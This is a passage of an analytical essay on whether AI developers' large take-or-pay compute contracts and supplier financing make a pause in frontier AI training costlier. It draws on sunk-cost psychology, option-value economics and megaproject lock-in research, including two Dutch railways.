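The Amazon figure for OpenAI is Amazon's $248 billion from both developers minus Anthropic's minimum. The listed suppliers account for all of OpenAI's $730.4 billion. OpenAI also made deals in October 2025 for 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD and 10 gigawatts from Broadcom, but the companies announced those deals in gigawatts, and the ledger seems to include no dollar value for them.

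OpenAI's spending plans are separate from its contracts. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing by 2030. By July the plan had reached $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). In a presentation prepared the same month for a computing deal, OpenAI put computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan cautions that part of the gap may come from counting infrastructure as well as computing. The $856 billion is the best current replacement for the $1.4 trillion, though it covers five years instead of eight and OpenAI can change it without breaking any promise.

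In the same presentation, OpenAI forecast that its revenue would rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but that it would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in over those years. The forecast shortfall had shrunk since May even though planned spending had grown. Stan explains that partners are financing much of the construction.

The Financial Times estimated in November 2025 that companies working with OpenAI were on course to owe almost $100 billion in connection with it. Oracle has since raised more, and on 20 November 2026 it announced that a final $20 billion sale of debt and shares had given it all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle does not expect positive cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year, and until then it is relying on OpenAI's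 payments and its creditors' willingness to wait.

SB Energy is much more exposed. OpenAI has signed 17 leases for about 8 gigawatts of capacity at its site in southern Ohio, where construction had not begun when the draft prospectus appeared. SB Energy describes itself as "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *SoftBank's SB Energy Files for IPO* (2026). It reports a backlog of about $439 billion, against revenue of $213.5 million in 2025. But it expects to earn only about $1 billion of the backlog within two years and calls the total "a hypothetical estimate", according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026).

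### Nvidia's guarantee

Lenders were not willing to rely on OpenAI alone for the Ohio site, and 李 reports that SB Energy's ability to finance it depends heavily on a backstop from Nvidia, meaning a promise to pay if the debtor cannot. Nvidia first proposed a guarantee of as much as $250 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). The guarantee it signed in August is capped at $105 billion and covers the value of the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*).

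If OpenAI ever leaves, Nvidia would owe money only if the buildings turned out to be worth less than the value it had guaranteed; it would not take over the rent. Such a shortfall is most likely if other AI companies do not want the buildings either. The tenant gives this kind of guarantee at Hyperion, but in Ohio it comes from Nvidia, which also sells the chips. Nvidia therefore stands to lose from a general slowdown in AI through both lower sales and its guarantee.

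Most of the exposure is still in the future, because the guarantees take effect gradually as builders complete the projects. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia could owe at most $118 billion across all its guarantees to partners and had not yet had to pay any of it.

### Anthropic's obligations

Anthropic's commitments are easier to check, because it had to describe its contracts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Reporters still reached different totals that day. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added up a different set of obligations. Anthropic had left its own total blank, and Global Data Center Hub points out that the measures in the filing can't simply be added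 because they overlap.

Kahn's total includes "at least" $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, but the actual amount could be lower. That figure includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, which is a maximum under contracts that Anthropic can leave in 2027.

Anthropic filled in the blank in its first amendment on 2 November, with $895.4 billion, and raised its minimum for Google by nearly $7 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion. The schedule appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026):

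- $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026.
- Anthropic projects $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.
- It expects substantially all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic's first year of payments looks manageable. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September would cover them almost twice, and it had another $14.8 billion of unused credit, according to Sean. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share sale would bring in $56 billion to $63 billion more before costs. Payments in later years depend on customers, whose firm contracts as of June came to only about $10.8 billion of future services, as Kahn reported. In December 2025, before Anthropic signed most of its present commitments, Amodei said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth so that it can still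 pay if demand falls short.

Anthropic took on most of its current purchase and lease obligations after it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, so those obligations cannot have forced that decision. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not started. By the end of June 2026 those figures were $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion. It signed its Google contract in March and its Amazon contract in April. Anthropic may well have been expecting these contracts while it rewrote the policy, and a company that expects to sign them has a motive to drop a pause commitment first. For the coalition argument, this is a weaker claim than that existing obligations left Anthropic no choice.

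Anthropic also had an ordinary commercial reason to sign long contracts. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, which it said costs "significantly more" than computing under its long contracts. That purchase and $2 billion of accounting charges for a donation programme took it from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A developer that wants to be free to stop buying computing has to pay more for it.

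### Suppliers that invest in their own customers

Many of the companies that collect these payments also fund the developers that make them. This is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends heavily with the supplier. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank. In the same post, it announced computing deals with Amazon and Nvidia. SoftBank also owns a stake in the landlord.

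Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic would cover only a minority of what it has committed to spend with them. Under this year's agreements, Google has bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon about $5 billion. Even if Anthropic also drew all the staged financing the two have promised, the money would cover about a quarter of its minimum bill at Google and less than a fifth of its minimum at Amazon. Customers and other investors have to supply the rest, so Google and Amazon could not keep Anthropic going for long by funding its payments to them.

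Circular financing gives one company several reasons to want the project to continue. Amazon sells Anthropic computing, owns part of it, and holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to it. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon attributed a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter primarily to its Anthropic shares. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and also provides up to $42 billion of financing for the rent. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose money on both the lease and the financing.

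The companies in the Ohio project have the most interconnected interests. OpenAI is SB Energy's tenant and has invested $500 million in it. SB Energy has promised to buy at least $50 million of software and services from OpenAI by 2028. Nvidia owns shares in both companies and has agreed to put $3 billion more into SB Energy around its listing. It also guarantees the buildings and expects to sell the chips inside them. A serious setback at OpenAI would hurt all of these investments at once.

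Cape Fear Advisors is less alarmed by circular financing, pointing out that suppliers in many heavy industries take shares in customers and guarantee their leases when capital is needed before revenue arrives. This is a good argument against seeing circular financing as a sign of fraud, but it does not weaken the claim that such financing gives suppliers a stake in uninterrupted growth, since a railway's suppliers would also have had that stake.

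Some suppliers also have reasons to let Anthropic slow down. In its S-1, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reported. If Anthropic stalled, Google would lose a customer and part of its investment, but it would also face a weaker rival and have more chips for its own models. Amazon would still have other customers, since its contract with Anthropic makes up about 19% of its cloud backlog. Nscale, a young cloud company, depends far more on Anthropic. Their contract is worth up to $44.6 billion, while Nscale's 2025 revenue was $33 million. The strongest supporters of uninterrupted growth may therefore be small builders and their lenders, rather than the large companies that have invested the most.

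Share prices suggest that OpenAI's fortunes affect several other companies. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had been assuming about $70 billion. The gap was largely due to definitions, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI does not. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6%, AMD's and Broadcom's 5%, and Nvidia's 3%. One day's prices cannot prove the cause, but none of these companies had published any news about OpenAI.

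### How much of the money is legally binding

Roughly half to three quarters of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments may be binding. AIStockWire's ledger lists $441.7 billion of contracts, about half the total, that Anthropic can cancel only if the supplier breaches the contract or fails to deliver. The other half is less certain. It includes many leases that had not started by 30 September, and Anthropic can end some of these, while others depend on the landlord obtaining permits or finance. The share would be about three quarters if every lease turned out to bind and only the $218 billion of contracts that Anthropic can partly cancel were excluded. The range is approximate because the ledger and the filing do not count exactly the same contracts.

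OpenAI is much harder to judge. It has no public filing, and its suppliers' published documents leave out the cancellation terms for $688 billion of its $730.4 billion in commitments. Other evidence suggests that OpenAI could not cancel these contracts freely. Oracle reported $664 billion of remaining performance obligations, or contracted work it has yet to deliver, at the end of August. That figure almost certainly includes the OpenAI contract, and accounting rules generally exclude work that a customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. Amazon and Microsoft also required firm minimums from Anthropic, and had little reason to give OpenAI easier terms.

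OpenAI and Anthropic have together signed contracts worth about $1.4 trillion, which matches Altman's 2025 figure only by coincidence. Public documents show that just under a third of the total is non-cancellable. If OpenAI's undisclosed terms are as strict as Anthropic's, the share is about four fifths. The higher share is probably closer to the truth for the signed contracts, but both would fall if the measure were OpenAI's spending plans or the $500 billion announced for Stargate.

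A binding contract is also worth only what the debtor can pay. Zinner notes that Anthropic's promises give suppliers a right to the money but don't ensure that Anthropic will have it. This is a bigger problem for OpenAI, which owes Oracle alone about eight times its expected 2026 revenue. If OpenAI fell behind, Oracle could sue, but it would probably recover more by accepting a smaller contract or later payments and keeping OpenAI in business.

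## Sunk costs, fixed obligations and what a pause really costs

The argument's second premise is that commitments like these raise the cost of pausing. People who hold it often speak of sunk costs, meaning costs that nobody can now recover or avoid. By that definition, a take-or-pay contract creates a sunk cost on the day the buyer signs, years before the buyer pays anything. Economics textbooks teach that a sunk cost should not influence a decision, because it is the same whichever option one picks. By that reasoning alone, Anthropic's $900.9 billion would be no reason to keep training.

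Decision-makers may weigh sunk costs even though textbooks advise against it, and past spending sometimes provides information that they should consider. A pause also saves no money on bills that the company must pay anyway.

### Why people finish what they have paid for

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether theatre-goers ignore sunk costs, as the textbook rule says they should. The Ohio University Theater ticket office sold season tickets to its first 60 buyers at a randomly assigned price of $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8. All the buyers then held the same tickets, so the price should not have affected how often they went. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, after about six months, the groups did not differ significantly.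 The sample was small, and the early difference is significant only on a test that assumes its direction in advance.

In their best-known experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked 48 students to imagine running a company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster, cheaper plane. Of the 48 students, 41 said they would still spend the last 10%. Another 60 students had to decide whether to start the same plane with $1 million when nothing had yet been spent, and only 10 said yes. Training in economics did not seem to help, since students who had just studied sunk costs did no better than others on a similar question about ski trips.

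Arkes and Blumer attribute the sunk cost effect to people not wanting to look wasteful. They also found that students who had "invested" in the plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success, compared with 34% among those who had not. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel later told some participants exactly how likely their project was to succeed. Those participants still favoured continuing, so people can make the error without overestimating the odds.

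Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested how personal responsibility affects further spending. Business students played an executive who divided research money between two parts of a company. They then learned how the favoured part had performed, and divided another $20 million. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave the favoured part about $13 million, compared with about $9 million in the other groups. Arkes and Blumer's evidence on responsibility was mixed. When they described the aircraft company as somebody else's, the share who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%, but a similar change to the ski question made no difference. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of research on escalation of commitment, found that money already spent and personal responsibility both tend to go with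 further spending.

This applies only partly to AI developers. The students had no advisers and no money at stake. Ronayne and colleagues (2021), as summarised in the reference entry *sunk cost fallacy*, found that a capacity for reflection can reduce the error. A pause also doesn't have to waste anything. If people carry on because they hate to look wasteful, the effect should be strongest when a developer considers scrapping a finished model, and weak when it considers starting the next run six weeks late.

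The finding about optimism is more worrying. The students had nothing to gain from rating the plane's chances too highly. Executives who judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate have usually approved the spending themselves, as had the students who persisted most in Staw's experiment. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on safety judgements, so the comparison is only an analogy, but it adds to the case for an outside judge.

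Some people have tried to exploit the sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed, because nobody would stop the work once there was "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

### When past spending is a good reason to continue

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), by the economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon, argues that reacting to past spending is often rational. What a project has cost so far can help predict how much more it will need. A company that finishes what it starts earns a reputation that helps it find partners. And a company that has spent most of its money may not be able to afford an alternative project.

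A developer that is three quarters of the way through a training run has only the last quarter left to pay for, and gets the whole model in return. Finishing can then be sensible even if starting was a mistake. A run is therefore much easier to postpone before it starts than to abandon halfway. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 came before pretraining had begun, when stopping is cheapest. But when a project's total cost is uncertain, having already spent far more than planned can be a sign that the end is a long way off.

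Reputation is harder to assess, because a developer can damage it either by pausing or by failing to pause. Companies that borrow to build data centres for OpenAI want to know that it will still be there to rent them, and a long pause would make them more cautious about the next deal. But a developer that has promised to pause also loses credibility if it doesn't. Lenders probably care more about whether a developer will keep renting, and regulators about whether it will keep its promise to pause.

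### The arithmetic of a pause

Psychology isn't needed to explain how money that a developer owes but has not yet paid affects its decision whether to pause. Suppose a developer stops its research computing for a while. Let L be the profit it loses, before counting the computing bill. Let C be what it would have spent on research computing in that period, and f the share of C that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Let r be the fraction of the owed capacity's value that it can recover by using the chips for other work or reselling them.

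If the developer carries on, it earns L and pays C. If it pauses, it gives up L, pays only fC, and recovers rfC. The difference is the net cost of the pause:

Net cost = L − (1 − f)C − rfC

Here (1 − f)C is the cost the developer avoids, and rfC is the value it still gets from capacity it must pay for.

The value of C comes from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 and is not very reliable. Kahn reported that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts its entire computing and infrastructure expense, including the cost of serving customers, at $8.945 billion. Zinner's figure for the total, 55% of revenue, agrees with the lower number. The $9.7 billion may include other research spending, such as salaries. Subtracting Kahn's $2.4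 billion for serving customers from the lower total leaves about $6.5 billion for research. The table uses $9.7 billion, so its entries may be about 50% too high.

It shows how much a six-month pause would save for different values of f and r. The pause pays for itself if the lost profit, L, is smaller than the saving.

| Share owed regardless | Nothing recovered (r = 0) | Half recovered (r = 0.5) | All recovered (r = 1) |
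|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | $9.7 billion | $9.7 billion | $9.7 billion |
| f = 0.5 | $4.85 billion | $7.28 billion | $9.7 billion |
| f = 1 | Nothing | $4.85 billion | $9.7 billion |

With f = 1 and r = 0, the developer pays $9.7 billion whether it trains or pauses. Take-or-pay contracts therefore remove the saving that a pause would have brought, without adding a payment. This makes it a little misleading to say that they would force a paused developer to pay billions for nothing.

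The net cost of a pause can also be written as L − C + f(1 − r)C, which separates the two rival explanations. Competition acts mainly through L, because losing customers to a competitor reduces profit. Commitments act through f(1 − r)C, which is how much more a pause costs than it would if the developer could cancel everything.

For Anthropic, f is close to 1 in the short run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, about 24% of the total, came from agreements that Anthropic or its suppliers might still end, or whose conditions had not yet been met. Of the $69.8 billion due within a year, $4.3 billion, about 6%, came from such agreements. If research capacity is on the same terms as the rest, f is about 0.94 for the coming year. f would be lower for a longer pause, because contracts such as the one with SpaceXAI become easier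 to leave.

At first-half spending rates, six weeks of research computing cost at most $2.2 billion. If 94% of that is unavoidable (f = 0.94), a developer that stopped all research computing for six weeks would save only about $130 million. Anthropic's actual delay must have saved even less, since it postponed one run and other research continued.

The same arithmetic makes further training look cheap. According to Arkes and Blumer, Thomas Edison's lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s, and he increased output by 25% for only 2% more cost because so much of the cost was fixed. He sold the extra lamps in Europe. A developer that has already promised to pay for its chips is in a similar position. If it has no better use for them, the next run costs little more than staff time, so even a modest expected gain is enough to justify it. Commitments can therefore keep a developer training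 even if no one commits the sunk cost fallacy.

### Suppliers' side of the account

When a developer can cancel, its saving is somebody else's loss. Suppose that the supplier can rent out the abandoned capacity for the same fraction, r, of its value. The supplier then loses (1 − f)C − r(1 − f)C. Adding that to the developer's net cost gives the cost to both together:

L − rC

Contract terms decide how the developer and its suppliers share the cost of a pause, but they don't change the total, if we ignore the electricity that suppliers save when chips are off. So looser contracts would not make an investor coalition as a whole any happier about a pause. They would give the developer less reason to resist one, and the cloud companies and their lenders more reason.

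Whether that helps depends on who has more say over the decision. If a developer writes its own safety framework and decides when the conditions apply, it is probably the most important party to relieve. But a supplier like SB Energy, which depends heavily on OpenAI, could not easily absorb a cancelled lease.

### What else the chips could do

Computing was scarce in 2026, which makes r high. If Anthropic had paused some research in the third quarter, it could have used the freed chips to serve customers and bought less of the expensive short-notice computing that Rijo describes. Each dollar it owed for capacity would then have replaced more than a dollar of other spending, so r would have been above 1 for a while.

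This could not have gone on for long. Serving customers took only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of the year, so customers would have had to use nearly four times as much computing to fill the research chips as well. At the third quarter's growth rate, that would have taken less than a year, but the growth depended partly on the prospect of better models.

A developer could also resell capacity, if its contracts allow it, at a price that would depend on who else was pausing. If Anthropic paused alone, its rivals would want both its chips and its customers, so r and L would both be high. If every developer paused, L would shrink because nobody would fall behind, but r would fall sharply because they would all be trying to sell capacity at once.

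So commitments matter more in a joint pause than in a lone one, because a developer pausing alone could find other uses for its chips. At Anthropic's first-half spending, f(1 − r)C could reach about $9 billion for a six-month joint pause and might be close to zero for a lone one. This gives some support to the claim that resistance to a pause would remain even if rivalry ended. It also suggests that competition explains more of what has happened so far, since every pause to date has involved only one company.

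Chips also lose value while they stand idle, because newer ones do the same work for less money. For a developer that rents its chips, this loss belongs in r, which falls as a pause goes on and the old capacity becomes less attractive to anyone else. Adding it to the rent as well would count the same loss twice. If Anthropic stopped for a year, it would lose a fifth of the term of its five-year chip leases with Broadcom.

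### Sales of existing models

An obvious objection is that a pause in training doesn't affect current sales. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's delay does not change the availability of its current models. If L is close to zero, a pause would do the developer little harm, whatever its contracts say.

The reply is right about the first weeks or months, but it gets weaker with time because Anthropic's customers can leave quickly. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn, and many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The $10.8 billion of future services that customers had firmly ordered by June equals less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. So far, customers have bought more. Rijo reports a net revenue retention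 of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Presumably they could also reduce their spending that quickly.

Anthropic's third quarter offers some evidence of what happens when a developer's models fall behind. Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled that quarter, when users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Its revenue grew 47%, down from 144% the quarter before. Seasonal habits and the company's size may explain some of the slowdown. Weaker models seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth without shrinking its existing business, at least over three months.

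A rough calculation suggests that a six-week delay could cost Anthropic more in lost growth than it would save in computing. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. Suppose revenue would have kept rising by that amount every quarter, all the growth came from new models, and the delay pushed the whole path back by six weeks. Revenue would then be about $2.5 billion a quarter lower than without the delay, or $10 billion over a year. Serving customers costs Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so it would lose about $8.5 billion of profit. Even if it could cancel all its research computing for those six weeks, it would save only $2.2 billion.

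Those assumptions are harsh, and investors do not seem to have shared them. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to better protect it against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This was probably the same delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. Investors still bought a record amount of its shares, and Nolan reported that the price rose after Amodei's announcement. They may have thought, as Lifland's estimate implies, that the six-week delay would barely slow Anthropic's progress.

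For a company growing this fast, L could be much larger than anything the contracts could save or cost. This was not always true of Anthropic, which spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to Zinner. If more than half of that spending was for research and Anthropic could have cancelled that part, a pause would have saved more than the company's entire revenue. Inflexible contracts make the most difference to a developer that spends heavily on research and earns little. OpenAI, which has a forecast cash shortfall of $278 billion by 2030, is closer to that position than Anthropic now is, so its undisclosed cancellation terms probably matter more.

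### How long Anthropic could keep paying

A pause can be affordable on average and still ruin a company that runs out of cash. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, by Mowshowitz's count. Its November share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but part of that went to existing shareholders who were selling their own shares. A cautious estimate of Anthropic's portion is $56 billion, the low end of what it had expected to receive, which would bring its cash to $187 billion.

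Against this, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and another $381 billion by the end of 2030, which is about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. Its other costs were about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, a rate of $16 billion a year. The next table shows when Anthropic would run out of money if it paid all its commitments, it raised no new funds and its revenue stayed constant.

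| Yearly revenue during the pause | Money runs out |
|---|---|
| None | Mid-2028 |
| $34 billion (half the third-quarter rate) | Early 2029 |
| $68 billion (the third-quarter rate) | Spring 2030 |

Anthropic could therefore survive a pause in training of a year or more, even if it lost half its customers' business at once. To pay everything due by the end of 2030, it would need to average about $78 billion a year in revenue, only 15% above the third-quarter rate.

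The calculation is partly optimistic. It leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments under agreements without a fixed price, which Radar Digital reports separately from the main total, and it stops in 2030, when Anthropic would have no cash and almost half of its commitments still to pay. It is also partly pessimistic, because some of the other costs involve no cash and Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

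Trouble would also start well before the money ran out. Suppliers are borrowing and building against payments that Anthropic has promised for the 2030s, and they would start to worry before 2030 if it stopped growing. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, as Kahn reported. Amodei has said that if the company buys too little capacity, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it buys too much, its revenue may not cover the bill, according to EconoTimes. A developer that signs for enough capacity to grow fast has in effect promised its suppliers that it will grow fast. It can keep that promise through a pause of a few weeks, and perhaps a year, but not through an indefinite one.

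### The value of waiting

Besides any savings, a pause can be valuable because it lets a developer decide later, when it knows more. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck illustrate this in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) with a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. The investment is irreversible because nobody will buy the factory back. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there permanently. The interest rate is 10%.

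If the investor builds today, the expected sales are worth $2,200 in today's money and the expected profit is $600. If the investor waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the expected profit is $773. By waiting, the investor loses a year's sales but avoids being stuck with a factory that loses money. An investor who builds at once gives up the extra $173, which economists call the option value of waiting.

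Option value matters when a developer decides whether to sign for computing years ahead. Like building a factory, signing a long take-or-pay contract commits the developer before it knows how much it will want to train or how dangerous its models will be. The premium for buying computing at short notice is roughly the price of keeping the freedom to stop. A developer that thought a long pause was likely would be more willing to pay it. Anthropic's long contracts imply that it either thought a long pause unlikely or expected to have other uses for the chips.

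The other decision is whether to train or release the next model. Some possible harms are irreversible, because nobody can recall a stolen model or undo an attack it helped carry out. Anthropic is using its six-week delay to improve security and alignment, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the delay produces useful knowledge, it has a value, V, and the developer should pause whenever V exceeds L − (1 − f)C − rfC.

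V is smaller for the developer for two reasons. First, waiting is worthwhile in the factory example because the opportunity is still there next year. If a rival takes the market in the meantime, the investor who waits loses some or all of the value of waiting, so competition also discourages a pause in this way. Second, the developer captures only part of V. If a pause prevents a catastrophe, most of the benefit goes to people with no shares in the company or contract with it, while the investor coalition bears nearly all of the cost.

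## Why large projects are seldom stopped: the findings of megaproject research

Much of the evidence on sunk costs comes from students making decisions about hypothetical planes, whereas research on megaprojects covers real railways, dams, tunnels and Olympic Games that governments and companies paid for. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) defines a megaproject as a complex venture that typically costs $1 billion or more, takes many years to develop and build, and involves many public and private parties. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar at Oxford and Copenhagen, and his colleagues have built the largest database of big projects, and his work attracts most of the criticism in the field.

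A large AI data centre campus easily fits the definition of a megaproject. If owners usually finish megaprojects even after the case for them has weakened, that supports the argument that large investor coalitions make frontier AI projects harder to pause or cancel, provided that AI projects resemble megaprojects in the ways that matter.

### How often big projects meet their targets

In 2014 Flyvbjerg reported that nine out of ten megaprojects cost more than planned. Rail projects ran 44.7% over budget on average, and demand fell 51.4% short of the forecast. Flyvbjerg estimated that about one project in ten met its budget, one in ten its schedule and one in ten its expected benefits, and multiplied these rates to conclude that only one in a thousand met all three. That calculation assumes the three are unrelated, which can't be right, since late projects tend to cost more.

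Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner gave the results of a later count without this problem on Next Big Idea Club in 2023, when they published a book on the subject. Nearly 48% of projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. The share on budget is much higher than in the 2014 count, probably because the newer database includes many projects that cost far less than $1 billion.

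The most detailed cost figures come from *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), which compares 11,011 projects of 23 types. It measures each project's cost overrun, adjusted for inflation, from the final investment decision until the project went into service. The table shows some of the types.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
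|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

Information technology (IT) projects have a high average cost overrun because of a few disasters, although fewer than a fifth went more than 50% over budget. When the worst cases are this bad, the average is a poor guide to how the next project will turn out.

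Owners of 5,596 of the 11,011 projects, about half, paid more than they had budgeted and finished anyway.

### How a low estimate wins approval

Flyvbjerg attributes most overruns to optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation. Optimism bias is a sincere tendency to expect things to go better than they usually do. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, firmly favoured misrepresentation as the explanation. They found underestimates in 20 countries and no improvement over 70 years, whereas honest forecasters would presumably have learned from their errors. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, were more cautious and described cases between the two, in which planners come to believe the estimates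 that suit them.

Either cause has the same effect on which projects go ahead, an effect Flyvbjerg calls "survival of the unfittest". When several proposals compete for money, the one with the most understated cost looks best on paper and is also likely to go furthest over budget.

An invented example shows how the low estimate later protects the project from cancellation. Suppose a railway will bring benefits worth $10 billion. Its promoters say it will cost $8 billion, but the true figure is $14 billion. A government that knew this would refuse to build it. But if the government learns the true cost only after spending $5 billion, it should finish the railway, because finishing will cost another $9 billion and bring $10 billion of benefits. The country still loses $4 billion overall. Finishing becomes the better choice once spending passes $4 billion, so promoters who hide the true cost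 until then can get the railway built without anyone committing the sunk cost fallacy.

Some politicians have been open about this. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 about a transport terminal that was some $300 million over budget. His advice for such projects was to "Start digging a hole and make it so big, there's no alternative" to paying for the rest.

Flyvbjerg also explains why big projects have so many supporters. Engineers enjoy pushing technology further, politicians want visible monuments, companies and trade unions expect money and jobs, and designers want to build something beautiful. Together they form a strong coalition that works for more such projects. This is close to the coalition argument about AI, though many of the supporters he describes have no money at risk.

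### Two Dutch railways

Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, asked when a project passes the point at which anyone can still stop it. They looked for four signs of lock-in:

- **Sunk costs:** decision-makers continue despite poor results because they have already invested time or money.
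- **Need for justification:** they defend the decision against new evidence so as not to admit a mistake.
- **Escalating commitment:** they fix on one solution, sign agreements that presuppose it, or act for political reasons.
- **Inflexibility and closure of alternatives:** they refuse to revise earlier choices or to consider other options seriously.

They then looked for these signs in two projects. One was the Betuweroute, a freight railway of about 160 kilometres that connects the port of Rotterdam with the German network. The government put it in a national transport plan in 1990, before anyone had researched the alternatives, and never fully considered carrying more freight on inland waterways. In 1992 the cabinet began the formal planning procedure, although politicians were still arguing about whether the country needed the line. A parliamentary inquiry later found that this made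 the decision harder to reverse, as the cabinet had intended. The plan assumed that private investors would help pay. When that proved impossible, politicians thought it was too late to withdraw.

HSL-South is the Dutch part of the high-speed line from Amsterdam to Brussels and Paris. It had more public support, so its backers had less need to justify it. International agreements did more to lock it in, because they committed the Netherlands to new track and a design speed of 300 kilometres an hour before parliament had voted. None of the arguments for that speed turned out to be accurate.

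Cantarelli and colleagues distinguish lock-in before the formal decision to build from lock-in after it. Parliament formally decided to build both lines in 1996, but the researchers date the real decision to 1992, when the planning procedures began. The measured overrun depends heavily on which date is used.

| Railway | Final cost | Overrun from the 1996 estimate | Overrun from the 1992 estimate |
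|---|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | €4.66 billion | 12.7% | 64.6% |
| HSL-South | €7.17 billion | 110% | 404% |

Working backwards from these figures gives an increase in the estimate for the Betuweroute from about €2.8 billion in 1992 to €4.1 billion in 1996, and in the estimate for HSL-South from about €1.4 billion to €3.4 billion. Changes to the plans may account for part of these increases. But parliament approved HSL-South after its expected cost had more than doubled, so a late discovery of the true cost can't fully explain why the project went ahead.

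After 1996, lock-in affected the design more than the decision whether to build. The minister ruled out putting the Betuweroute underground, and the government gave HSL-South's contractors such a detailed design that they had little room to find a cheaper one.

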